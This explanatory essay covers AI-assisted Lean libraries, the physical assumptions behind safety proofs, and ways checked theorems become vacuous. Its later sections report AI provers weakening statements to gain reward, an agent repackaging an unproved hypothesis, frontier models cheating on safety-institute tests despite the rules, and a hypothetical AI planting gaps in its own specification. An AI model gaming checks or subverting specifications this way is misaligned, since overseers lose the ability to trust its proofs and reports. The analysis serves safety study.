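Tau Ceti shows early signs of reuse. The *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists nine packages that depend on it. One is Tau Ceti's own collection of roadmaps, and two are versions of Hex, another of the Lean FRO's AI projects. The others include a project on functions of several complex variables and Epsilon Eridani, which applies the same method to a library built on Mathlib, Physlib and Tau Ceti. The list doesn't show how much of Tau Ceti each package uses.

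### Lean Pool

Lean Pool has the more modest aim of stopping finished projects from decaying. Vasily Ilin and Justin Asher created it at a University of Washington hackathon. Its *lean-pool* page lists 129 projects, written by people or AI, with 900,009 lines in total. Each project must be complete, work with the latest Mathlib and pass automatic checks. An AI model also reviews whether the project is significant enough to include.

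Most of the projects are independent, so two of them can define the same concept differently. A team that finds a missing theorem in Lean Pool can compile it alongside current Mathlib, but may have to translate the definitions.

| Library | Who writes the code | Who reviews it | Structure | What happens when Mathlib changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People, some with AI help | People | One library | Whoever makes the change repairs the rest |
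| Merely true (proposed) | Mostly AI | Nobody | Up to contributors | Maintainers delete broken files |
| Lean Pool | People and AI | AI | Separate projects | Projects must move to the new version |
| Tau Ceti | AI | AI, with rubrics written by people | One library | AI agents repair the code |

### What breaks when Mathlib changes

Most of the repairs are simple. When Mathlib's contributors rename a theorem, they keep the old name working for several months, and Lean warns anyone who uses it. Projects that update regularly can switch to the new name before the old one is removed, after which code that still uses the old name no longer compiles.

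Changes to basic definitions can affect many theorem statements. One example in Baanen and colleagues' paper is the separation of order from algebra that made Mathlib compile faster. To assume that M has a commutative multiplication and a compatible order, a user used to write the first line below and now writes the second:

```lean
[OrderedCommMonoid M]
[CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]
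```

The mathematics is the same, but every theorem that used the old form needs editing.

Improvements to Mathlib can break some proofs. Suppose a proof uses `simp` to simplify an equation and then `rw` to replace a particular expression in the result. If Mathlib adds a lemma that lets `simp` simplify the equation further, that expression may disappear and `rw` will fail. One of Mathlib's linters warns about this combination. Other projects can use the same linters, and running them on AI-written code would prevent some of this breakage.

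AI is well suited to repairing proofs, because the statement stays fixed and the kernel checks the result. The kernel gives less protection when contributors correct a definition in Mathlib. A later theorem that uses the definition may still compile, but its meaning has changed, and someone has to decide whether it is still the theorem people wanted.

To keep each repair to Tau Ceti small, a program checks every hour for a recent version of Mathlib that has compiled successfully. It proposes an update to that version, and agents repair Tau Ceti until everything passes. The program then chooses a newer version. A difficult repair can take several sessions, so an update is not necessarily completed every hour.

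### Who pays for repair

People who contribute to Tau Ceti currently pay for the AI that writes their code. The organizers pay for the initial tests and reviews but say they have hardly any budget for them. They want large contributors, such as AI companies, to eventually cover the cost of reviewing everyone's code by providing money, tokens or their own models. Workers choose repairs and reviews first, so someone who starts a worker to extend the theory of differential equations may initially pay to fix other people's code for algebra.

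The cost of repair grows with a library's length. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the lines need rewriting each month, at RepoProver's price of 77 cents a line. Two million lines would then cost about $185,000 a year to maintain, and 20 million about $1.85 million. The price per line will probably fall. But if AI makes a library ten times longer than necessary, the extra lines add to the cost of every update even if no person reads them, so careful design still saves money when machines do all the work.

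Greater length also requires more storage. In a December 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Myers thought that even a library 100 times the size of Mathlib could stay in one repository, but that it would need better tools. Without them, even a project that used only a small part of the library might have to store 500 GB of compiled files.

### Libraries from competing companies

In the sloplib debate, Bryan Wang predicted that cooperation would fail before the technology did. AI companies might each keep a private library, especially when a famous open problem seemed within reach, and each would then pay to formalize the same foundations. Gloeckle and colleagues estimated that formalizing the foundations of modern research would cost $100 million to $1 billion, so five companies working separately would spend $500 million to $5 billion.

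Publishing the code would not make the libraries compatible. If five companies each defined Buzzard's 1,000 missing concepts, connecting the libraries would take 4,000 proofs of equivalence, four for each concept.

Some definitions would not even be equivalent. Chow (2025), in *Mathlib as a source of definitions*, gives the Fourier transform as an example. It breaks a signal into frequencies, and engineers use it to design controllers. Two common versions are

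F(ξ) = ∫ f(x) e^(−2πixξ) dx and G(ω) = ∫ f(x) e^(−ixω) dx.

F and G are related by G(ω) = F(ω/2π), so a signal that appears at frequency 1 in F appears at 2π in G. If both were in the same project, Lean would treat them as different functions. But a person or an agent who mistook a theorem about one for a theorem about the other could set a controller's frequency limit that was wrong by a factor of about six.

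So far the companies have shared more than Wang feared. Harmonic published large parts of its internal library in August 2025, and its employee Yury Kudryashov prepared some of the code for Mathlib. In *Harmonic contributions to Mathlib*, Morrison (2025) praised the code's quality and gave Kudryashov much of the credit. Anthropic has published its Fermat code, and Axiom has published its formalization of the Stacks Project.

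Most AI-written code still arrives unprepared for inclusion in a library. In February 2026, *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization* (Paris, 2026) offered the Mathlib community a selection from about 28,800 lines written by AI agents, without claiming that any of it was ready for the library. Somebody would have to find the useful lemmas, compare them with what Mathlib has and rewrite them.

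Wang was not very optimistic about a shared AI library, but he argued that if people are going to produce the code anyway, one library that follows Mathlib is better than many that diverge. Tau Ceti's organizers ask research projects to contribute their general groundwork and publish the final result separately. They promise to leave recent research to the people working on it, and to delete material if it gets in the way of a student's project. They won't hold off on standard graduate-level mathematics while others work on it, and that includes much of what the barrier theorem needs.

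## Physical idealizations and the judgment they require

Suppose Mathlib or Tau Ceti one day contains all of applied mathematics. An engineer who wants to prove that a car stops in time could look up every known fact about the equation

dv/dt = −μg,

in which friction reduces the speed v at a constant rate. The library would also have theorems about dv/dt = −μg − cv², which adds air resistance, and about equations in which friction depends on the temperature of the tyres. All of these theorems would be correct, but they wouldn't show which equation describes this car. To find that out, the engineer has to take measurements and decide how close a match is close enough.

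Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, connect a proof to a machine through an implication. If the model is safe, and the assumptions linking the model to the real system hold, then the real system is safe. Lean can check a proof that the model is safe, but the assumptions are partly about the world. The researchers collected 423 such assumptions from 104 papers on control and verification. Assumptions about the model were the most common. These papers were often vague about sensors and rarely stated what they assumed about neural networks.

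### A correct theorem with the wrong friction

On a level road, the friction force on a braking car is at most μ times the car's weight, so the car loses up to μg of speed each second. At that rate it stops after v/(μg) seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, which gives the earlier formula for the stopping distance, v²/(2μg).

Suppose, for illustration, that the friction coefficient μ is 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) then stops in 29 m on the dry road and 51 m on the wet one. A safety proof that assumes 0.7 certifies a gap of about 29 m, but on the wet road the car would still be moving at 13 m/s (47 km/h) when it reached the obstacle. Lean would not catch the wrong value, since it would accept the same derivation even with μ = 7.

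The formula also leaves out air resistance, but this error is safe because air resistance only shortens the stopping distance. The same omission can be dangerous when one car follows another. The follower needs a gap equal to its own stopping distance minus that of the car in front, plus an allowance for reaction time. If the vehicle in front is a tall van with a lot of air resistance, it stops in a shorter distance than the formula predicts, and the gap may be too small. So whether an idealization is acceptable depends on how people will use the result.

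*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines a following-distance rule of this kind, which Intel and Mobileye used in their self-driving test cars. It shows that the original formula compared only where the two cars stop. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 9 m/s² comes up behind one at 20 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s². The rear car needs 50 m to stop and the front car 67 m, so without a reaction delay the formula requires no gap. But the rear car is faster for the first 1.7 seconds and gains 8.3 m in that time, so it crashes if it starts less than 8.3 m behind. A proof assistant could have checked the original formula without revealing this problem, because the mistake was made in translating "the cars do not collide" into mathematics.

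### Common idealizations and what justifies them

| Idealization | What can justify it | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | Scale: the parts bend far less than the allowed error | A long, light robot arm that places microchips |
| Constant friction | Measurements on the tyres and surfaces in use | Ice, worn tyres, a spilled load |
| No delay | An error bound: the system changes little before the controller reacts | Fast machines with slow sensors |
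| Independent noise | Measurements long enough to reveal patterns over time | Gusts of wind, a surface that misleads every reading |
| Closed system | Intended use: for example, a fence keeps people away from the robot | Public roads, shared airspace |

A delay can make a drone's controller unstable, not just slightly less accurate. Suppose the controller corrects the drone's height so that the error x follows x′ = −kx. The error dies away for every positive k. If the controller works from measurements that are τ seconds old, this happens only when kτ is less than π/2. With k = 10 per second, a delay of more than about 0.16 seconds makes the drone swing further and further from its planned height.

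The assumption of independent noise can matter just as much. In the earlier barrier example, with noise s = 1, the chance of ever reaching the unsafe level was at most e⁻⁶, or 0.25%. That calculation assumed that each random push is independent of the ones before. Gusts of wind last for a while. Suppose each short push has a correlation of 0.6 with the next one, 0.36 with the one after that, and so on. Over many steps, the variance of the total is then

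(1 + 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 4

times what it would be for independent pushes of the same size, so the noise behaves roughly like s = 2. The barrier bound becomes about e^(−1.5), or 22%. An engineer who measured only the size of individual pushes would miss this.

### Bounds in place of exact values

A proof can assume that μ is at least 0.4 instead of exactly 0.7, and so cover every value from 0.4 up. Other quantities can have bounds too, but each bound makes the required distance longer. The rows below add one allowance at a time for a car with a measured speed of 20 m/s.

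| Assumption | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| μ = 0.7, exact speed, no delay, level road | 29 m |
| μ is at least 0.4 | 51 m |
| The true speed is up to 0.5 m/s higher | 54 m |
| The brakes engage up to 0.5 seconds late | 64 m |
| The road slopes down by up to 5% | 72 m |

The last row relies on much weaker assumptions than the first, but they can still fail, as when a patch of ice violates the bound on μ.

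Very cautious bounds can make a machine useless. Koopman and colleagues calculated following distances for two cars at 25 m/s, which ranged from 1.4 m to 727 m depending on braking conditions. The longest is for a car on ice following one with excellent grip. The researchers propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry motorways or icy hills, and proving a safe distance for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified its region.

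Engineers can also put a bound on the error in the equation itself. Suppose the real system's rate of change differs from the model's by at most δ, and the model is Lipschitz with constant L. By Grönwall's inequality, two paths that start together are at most

(δ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

apart after time t. If δ is 0.1 m/s and L is 1 per second, this is 17 cm after one second but almost 15 m after five. This is a worst case, and a controller that keeps correcting the motion can often do much better, but someone still has to justify δ.

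An engineer can justify a bound by testing it. If it holds in about 3,000 independent trials, the engineer can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. The trials must also resemble the conditions of use, since 3,000 stops on dry roads don't test the bound in rain. Testing alone is impractical for much lower failure rates. Koopman and colleagues mention one failure per billion hours as a threshold for life-critical systems. Establishing that rate with the same confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. The case for such a low rate has to come mostly from an understanding of the physics.

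### Monitoring assumptions while the machine runs

A machine can also check its assumptions as it operates. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, which turns a proved model from a system like KeYmaera X into a program that compares the machine's behaviour with the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) presents a version for systems whose sensors give incomplete information.

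In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues used ModelPlex with a robot that follows a planned path. They proved in KeYmaera X that the robot stays close to the path and obeys the speed limits at its waypoints. Real robots never follow a curve exactly, so the model allows a tolerance, which they set at 1 m in their tests. One monitor checks each command from the untrusted controller, and another checks whether the robot's motion fits the model. If either check fails, the robot brakes.

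The engineers tested this in a driving simulator with more realistic physics than their model. Depending on the track and the driver, the motion failed the check between 4% and 66% of the time. The robot never violated its safety conditions, but when the physics doesn't fit the model, the strong guarantee no longer covers the emergency braking. Faster and rougher driving tended to break the model's assumptions more often, so the engineers had to trade performance against how often the proof applied. The proof also assumes perfect sensors.

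A monitor can also detect a problem too late. A car can estimate friction by braking gently now and then, but this doesn't reveal ice 40 m ahead. Suppose the car has 29 m of clear road and the friction coefficient could drop from 0.7 to 0.4 without warning. To be sure of stopping in time, it must drive at no more than 15 m/s, the safe speed for 0.4, so it can't safely go faster even when the monitor measures 0.7.

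Some assumptions are hard to check with a yes or no. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) proposes estimating the confidence in each assumption and combining the estimates into a level of trust in the proof at that moment. That level depends on how good the estimates are.

### Verified systems in the real world

In one example, a model of a small racing car didn't match the world. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer the car through corridors using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The verification tool Verisig then checked that, in their model, the car stayed at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to go round a corner. Verisig could handle networks that used about 40 beams, while a full scan has 1,081.

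The researchers then tried the verified controllers on the real car. With all the reflective surfaces in the corridor covered, it drove safely in roughly 90% of runs. It crashed more often when they left the surfaces uncovered. The model assumes that each beam returns the distance to the first wall it reaches, but shiny surfaces in the real corridor deflected some beams. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that these reflections appeared in the car's sensor readings as gaps in the walls.

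The model of the car's motion was a standard one and much less of a problem. Ivanov and colleagues even set the car's sideways slip to zero and didn't notice much difference at low speed. Once they knew about the LiDAR faults, they could reproduce the unsafe behaviour in simulation, but they couldn't train a controller to cope with the faults, at least with the methods of 2019.

Models can also leave out what people do. ACAS X, a system from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its safety proofs depend on assumptions about things like the pilot's reaction time, as *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) notes. Earlier models assumed a single decision maker. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models the encounter as a game, because two pilots who both want to avoid a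 collision may still get in each other's way.

### Dickson and Omohundro on real-world guarantees

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that problems like these rule out the strong guarantees supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope for. In his view, proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it over short periods. Even a good model needs accurate data about the starting conditions, and someone has to confirm that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

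One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its landing software for internal faults. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. He expects far greater difficulty with biological threats. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require someone to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

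Steve Omohundro, whose proposals with Max Tegmark were among those Dickson criticized, replied that the sciences already supply suitable models. Engineers have equations for gears and bridges and tables of material properties, and they know when these apply. AI could translate this knowledge into Lean and prove that a design follows it. Omohundro would also choose guarantees that need less modelling. For example, a DNA synthesizer that can make only sequences digitally signed by a regulator doesn't need a model of which sequences are harmful.

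He also pointed out that a proof about the future doesn't require simulating it. If a 1 kg weight on a frictionless spring with a stiffness of 1 N/m is released 1 m from its resting point, its energy stays constant, so it never moves more than 1 m from that point. Lean can check a proof that this holds for all future time.

But the spring in this proof is a closed system. Suppose an outside force of at most 0.01 N, a hundredth of the spring's greatest force at the start, pushes the weight back and forth in time with its motion. The swing grows by about 5 mm each second, and after 1,000 seconds the weight moves more than 5 m from its resting point. Friction in a real spring would limit this growth, but we can't tell from the proof how much.

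The racing car example supports both men's views. Omohundro was right that a standard model can describe a machine's motion well, but the car crashed because of its surroundings, as Dickson would expect. Similarly, in the braking example, nobody doubts Newton's laws at 20 m/s, but they don't give the value of μ on a particular road.

The signature rule answers part of Dickson's argument well, because the proof would be about electronics, which people understand far better than the effects of a virus on the body. A regulator would still have to judge which sequences are safe to sign, and models of electronics are idealizations too. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip, which can't happen in the usual digital model of a chip. Omohundro cites this attack and wants formal models of the underlying physics as well.

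His bridge example has another weakness, raised in the discussion of Dickson's post. Engineering rules work partly because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. An AI system trying to make it fall could look for a design that obeys every written rule and still collapses. A proof that the design follows the rules would not reveal that the bridge would collapse.

Dickson's argument is therefore strongest for open-ended harms, such as a chatbot's answer misleading someone, and weaker for a device with a narrow task in a controlled environment. Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

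### An error that formalization caught

Formalization is very good at finding mistakes in the reasoning that follows from a model. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, explains the error in the 2006 paper on two Higgs fields. The theory, a proposed extension of particle physics, is stable only if the fields' potential energy V can't fall without limit.

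The potential can be written as

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k),

where K ≥ 0 measures the size of the fields and k is a vector of length at most 1 that describes their relative configuration. According to the 2006 paper, the theory is stable exactly when every k satisfies one of two conditions: either J₄(k) is positive, or J₄(k) is zero and J₂(k) is not negative. This seems reasonable, because for any fixed k that meets the test, V has a lowest value as K varies. But stability requires a single lower limit that works for every k at once.

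Tooby-Smith found a potential with J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². It passes the test, because J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and then k₂ must be 0. Now take k₁ = cos t and k₂ = −sin t for a small positive angle t. The lowest value of V for this k is

−J₂²/(4J₄) = −sin² t/(4(1 − cos t)²),

which is about −1/t². It is roughly −100 at t = 0.1 and −10,000 at t = 0.01, so V has no lower limit and the theory is unstable.

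Tooby-Smith had expected a routine addition to Physlib and chose this paper partly because an error seemed unlikely. He believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has revealed in a physics paper, but he expects it to have little effect on later research because it concerns only potentials on the border between stable and unstable. Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues have since revised the 2006 paper, *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*. They thank Tooby-Smith and add the missing condition, that a single constant C must satisfy J₂² ≤ C·J₄ wherever J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive.

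The Lean proof doesn't show whether nature has a second Higgs doublet. The calculation also leaves out quantum corrections, as Maniatis and colleagues point out. Physicists have to judge that idealization by other means, including experiments.

### What AI can add to modelling

Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs well before it helped much with models. He was clearly right about proofs, and AI can now help with parts of the modelling too. The most routine part is fitting models to data. Ivanov and colleagues had to estimate several constants for their car's motor and acceleration, and an AI agent could fit many competing models to the same data and report where each one fails. The danger is that the agent could answer the wrong question precisely. With data from 10,000 stops on dry roads, it could estimate μ very accurately for dry roads but not for wet ones.

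AI could also help design the experiments. An engineer can estimate friction from a test stop with μ = v²/(2gd), where d is the measured stopping distance. An error of 0.5 m/s in the speed changes the estimate by about 10% at 10 m/s but only 5% at 20 m/s, so the faster test is more informative. An agent could do this calculation for hundreds of possible tests and choose the ones that would reduce the uncertainty most. People or robots would still have to carry out the tests on real roads.

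AI may help most by criticizing assumptions, because people forget things. Koopman and colleagues list overheated brakes, low tyre tread, potholes, a falling boulder that stops the car in front, and a spilled load of slime eels. An AI reviewer could check a safety proof against each of these, using the 423 assumptions in the survey as a starting list. Agents have already found missing conditions while formalizing published papers, but a failed proof or a counterexample exposed those omissions. There is no such signal when a model leaves out reflective walls.

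Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. On ice with μ = 0.1, a car at 20 m/s needs 204 m to stop. Few people would use a car that always kept that much clear road ahead, but one always driven as if μ were 0.4 would sometimes hit someone. We can estimate from data how often roads are that slippery and prove the stopping distance for each μ, but people would still have to decide how many injuries are acceptable in return for faster journeys. The pedestrians who bear much of the risk are often not the people who save time.

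## How a checked safety proof can be empty

Engineers who have found a good model of their machine still have to write the safety claim in Lean, and the claim may turn out to have no content. This is the simplest case:

```lean
def IsSafe (d : Drone) : Prop := True

theorem drone_is_safe (d : Drone) : IsSafe d := trivial
```

`True` is a proposition that always holds, so the first line makes every drone safe by definition, even one without propellers. The kernel accepts the theorem, which uses no `sorry` and no added axioms. The problem is easy to see when the two lines are adjacent, but in a real project the definition may be thousands of lines away from the theorem.

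*Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026), from a project on Spinoza's philosophy, describes a similar problem in an earlier draft, which contained a theorem called `A12_full_NOT_demotable_from_PSR_alone`. The name suggests a proof that something cannot be derived from a certain principle, but the statement was just `True`. The author had meant it as a citable label, and withdrew it because readers might mistake it for a machine-checked result.

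### Four ways to empty the barrier theorem

The barrier theorem limits the chance that a noisy system ever enters its unsafe set U. In outline, a Lean version might look like this:

```lean
theorem drone_safe (hX : IsSolution f s x₀ X) (hB : IsBarrier f s U B) :
    P.real {ω | ∃ t, X t ω ∈ U} ≤ B x₀
```

`IsSolution` means that X starts at x₀ and follows the equation with drift f and noise s. `IsBarrier` collects the three conditions on the barrier function B. The last line is the guarantee that the probability of X being in U at any time t is at most B(x₀), which was about 0.25% in the earlier example. The theorem can become empty without any change to that line.

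The hypotheses may be impossible to meet. One condition on B is that B(X) does not increase in expectation while X is outside U. A cautious author might instead require B(X) to fall by at least 0.01 per second on average in every state. No function can satisfy this for a system that keeps running. If B(X) starts at 0.0025, its average would have to be negative after a quarter of a second, but B is never negative. The theorem is then vacuous. It would be true even if it concluded that every drone crashes, because no B meets its hypotheses.

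Anyone who tries to apply the theorem to a particular drone will discover this mistake, because they must give Lean a B that meets the conditions. The mistake is more dangerous in a final result whose assumptions nobody has to prove, like Coelho's theorem about option prices.

The unsafe set may be empty. Suppose a drone is unsafe when it is 3 m or more above or below its planned height, and an agent writes this definition:

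```lean
def U : Set ℝ := {x | x ≤ -3 ∧ 3 ≤ x}
```

The definition of U uses ∧, which means "and", where it needed "or". No number is both below −3 and above 3, so U has no members. The constant function B = 0 now meets all three conditions. It is never negative, it never rises, and it is at least 1 at every point of U because U has no points. The theorem then gives a probability of 0 for entering U, which is lower than the correct 0.25%. The proof leaves no assumption unproved, but its result would hold even if the drone were falling out of the sky.

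The definition of a solution may exclude the real system. Someone used to ordinary differential equations might require a solution to have a derivative at every moment. The paths of Brownian motion are too jagged to have a derivative anywhere, so a drone with constant Brownian noise has no solutions in this sense, and any claim about all of its solutions is vacuously true.

In a subtler version, the definition does have solutions. Suppose engineers fitted the drone's equations to data on deviations of up to 2 m, and an agent builds that range into the definition, so that a solution has to stay within 2 m of the planned height. Every solution then avoids U, and the proof is very short. A drone hovering in still air satisfies the definition, but one that a gust carries 5 m off course does not, so the theorem doesn't cover the flights people were worried about.

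Finally, an added axiom may contradict the others. One step in the barrier argument is that a stochastic integral has expectation zero, which is true if its weights stay bounded. An agent that cannot prove this step might declare it as an axiom and leave out the condition. But a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss and stops at the first win always ends up one stake ahead. A stochastic integral with unbounded weights can imitate this strategy, fitting all the bets into one second, so that its value is 1 with probability 1. Its expectation is then 1, but by the axiom it is 0. If the library's integral allows such weights, the project can now prove that 0 = 1.

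### Why a contradiction proves everything

Once 0 = 1 is a theorem, we can multiply both sides by the probability p that a drone crashes and get 0 = p, which is a formal proof that the drone has no chance of crashing.

The same thing happens without numbers. Suppose a project has proved both A and "not A", and let Q be any statement. Because A is true, "A or Q" is true, and since A is also false, Q must be true. This proves Q without using anything about it. It is a basic rule of Lean's logic that every statement follows from `False`.

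A contradictory axiom makes the proof of every theorem that uses it worthless, whereas contradictory hypotheses affect only the theorem that contains them. The command `#print axioms` lists the axiom but doesn't check whether it conflicts with anything.

Approving axioms one at a time also doesn't establish that they are safe together. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* gives an example of two assumptions that together lead to a contradiction. The first is that two particular types with the same number of elements are equal, which is consistent with Lean's standard axioms. The second is that results computed by Lean's compiler are correct, which Mathlib does not allow its proofs to assume.

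Unnecessary axioms appear in published work. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on 13 versions of five well-known collections of Lean problems. The checks raised 199 warnings about axioms in ProverBench, which has 325 problems. If a file includes the statement to be proved as an axiom, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing that axiom.

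### An expected loss of zero

A specification can also fail without any contradiction or added axiom. Suppose people want to prove that a system's expected loss is at most some small number ε. The loss L is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its mean is

2 · ½ + 4 · ¼ + 8 · ⅛ + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite.

In Lean, an expectation is an integral, and Mathlib's *Bochner integral* defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0. The loss here is not integrable, so its expected value is 0 even though the loss is never less than 2. The statement "Expected loss is at most ε" is therefore true for every ε ≥ 0.

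Mathlib's contributors have good reason for this convention, which lets a user move a constant factor out of an integral without first proving that the integral exists. In a 2023 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Buzzard gave a similar reason for Lean's treatment of division by zero, which makes the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c hold even when c is 0. But under the convention for integrals, a proved upper bound of ε on a mean shows only that the mean is at most ε or that there is no finite mean. A proof that the expected loss equals a nonzero value, such as 3, would rule out this problem, because Mathlib has a lemma that a function with a nonzero integral must be integrable.

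The faulty specification can even penalize a safeguard. Suppose an engineer caps the loss at 2²⁰, about a million. The mean loss is then 21. If ε is 1, the system fails the specification with the cap and passes without it, so a program that searched for passing designs would remove the cap.

There are two simple ways to write the claim correctly:

```lean
-- True for this loss
∫ ω, L ω ∂P ≤ ε

-- False for this loss
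Integrable L P ∧ ∫ ω, L ω ∂P ≤ ε

-- Also false for this loss
∫⁻ ω, ENNReal.ofReal (L ω) ∂P ≤ ENNReal.ofReal ε
```

The second version adds the condition, from Mathlib's *Integrable functions*, that L is measurable and the mean of its absolute value is finite. The third uses another Mathlib integral, whose values range from 0 to ∞ inclusive. For a measurable loss that is never negative, this integral equals the true mean, which here is ∞ and so not below any finite ε. This works only if the result stays in that form, because Mathlib's conversion to an ordinary real number turns ∞ into 0, which brings the problem back.

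All three versions look like "expected loss is at most ε" to someone who doesn't know the convention. The convention also caused the mistake about infinite variance in Shum's textbook project.

### Honest mistakes

People can write an empty theorem without bad intent. Mei and Douglas found an example while formalizing the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST. One entry is about the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics. C(z) is 0 at infinitely many complex numbers with positive real and imaginary parts. The entry orders these zeros by their distance from the origin and gives the approximate position of the nth one.

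The AI-written Lean version instead assumed a complete list of these zeros in order of increasing real part, and no such list exists. Zeros far from the origin lie close to the real axis, and swapping the real and imaginary parts of a zero gives another zero. Some zeros therefore have real parts as close to 0 as you like, so none can come first in the list. The theorem had a complete proof, and all the AI judges that Mei and Douglas compared accepted it as faithful.

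Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a simpler case. A problem about a repeating sequence assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of the sequence. This can never hold, because 0 is smaller than N and shifting any sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, which makes 0 a period. Across all the problem collections they examined, their checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable proof that the statement was vacuous or impossible to prove. Several of the collections are versions of one another, so we can't turn these counts into an error rate.

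Some AI-written statements are as empty as the two-line drone example. *Lean-GAP* (2026), which covers graduate algebra problems, reports 14 cases in which a problem's central concept was defined as `True`. A reader who checks only the theorem will miss this, because the fault is in a definition the theorem uses. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, produced 85 cases in which the theorem's own conclusion was `True`.

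### Rewards for easy definitions

Training can make an occasional error more frequent. Suppose a model writes both the definitions and the proofs, and makes 1,000 attempts at a hard theorem. In 100 attempts, it accidentally drops a condition that made the theorem difficult, and 90 of those succeed. Of the 900 faithful attempts, only 45 succeed. Two-thirds of the attempts that Lean accepts are then unfaithful, although only a tenth of all attempts were. If developers reward the model for accepted proofs, it will learn to drop the condition more often. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model doesn't recognize that it is cheating.

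Some evidence suggests that weak statements improve provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues compared the original ProofNet benchmark with a version in which people had repaired the weakened statements, and the provers they tested solved fewer of the repaired problems. They also report that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug, since fixed, that made Lean report success without a finished proof. Aristotle proved a weaker version of one of Erdős's problems than Erdős had intended, and people noticed the error only because the proof was trivial. None of this shows that a model exploited these flaws deliberately, since search alone is enough to find them.

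A question can also be formalized as a statement that is true whatever the answer is. *Sage* (2026) considers problems that ask whether an integer with some property exists. If the Lean version is "either such an integer exists or it does not", a prover can get full credit by applying a rule of logic, without finding out whether the integer exists. A safety team could make the same mistake by asking for a proof that there is a set containing exactly the states from which the drone is safe. Such a set exists even if the drone is not safe from any state, because the set can be empty.

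Agents can also appear to make progress by assuming statements they haven't proved. In an early experiment for Trellis, a system that formalizes research papers, an agent wrote thousands of lines in which nearly every lemma relied on the same unproved hypothesis (Pegden, 2026, *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy*). It renamed and repackaged that hypothesis for about 150 rounds without proving it. Ilin's agent in the plasma project moved lemmas it couldn't prove into the theorem's assumptions.

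Developers now plan for this behaviour. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) lists weakening the theorem as one way an agent might game a checker, and classes it as reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task. The instructions in *AIProver* (2026) forbid agents from weakening a statement or adding hypotheses that make it trivial.

Models don't always follow instructions, however. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models broke explicit rules in cybersecurity tests that required finding a hidden piece of text. An AI monitor checked the record of each run for forbidden actions. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it, though nobody had prompted them to. In 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, GPT-5.5 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The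 Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

In some runs the models clearly knew the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. These were hacking tests, so we can't use the percentages to predict how often an agent will write an easy definition in Lean. But the tests show that current models sometimes take a forbidden shortcut to reach a goal.

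### A system with aims of its own

The models in these examples were trying to finish a task. A more serious worry is that an AI system with lasting aims its developers don't share might help write the specification that is supposed to restrain it. Developers could realistically give an AI this work. On the scale from 0 to 7 that Dalrymple and colleagues use for safety specifications, level 5 is a specification whose parts AI has written and people have checked.

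Such a system would benefit from a specification that permitted actions serving its aims. It could leave a gap in a definition, let an honest prover complete the proof, and later exploit the gap without violating the theorem. To do this, it would need aims that last beyond a single task, an understanding that the specification will limit it, and the ability to write a gap that reviewers overlook.

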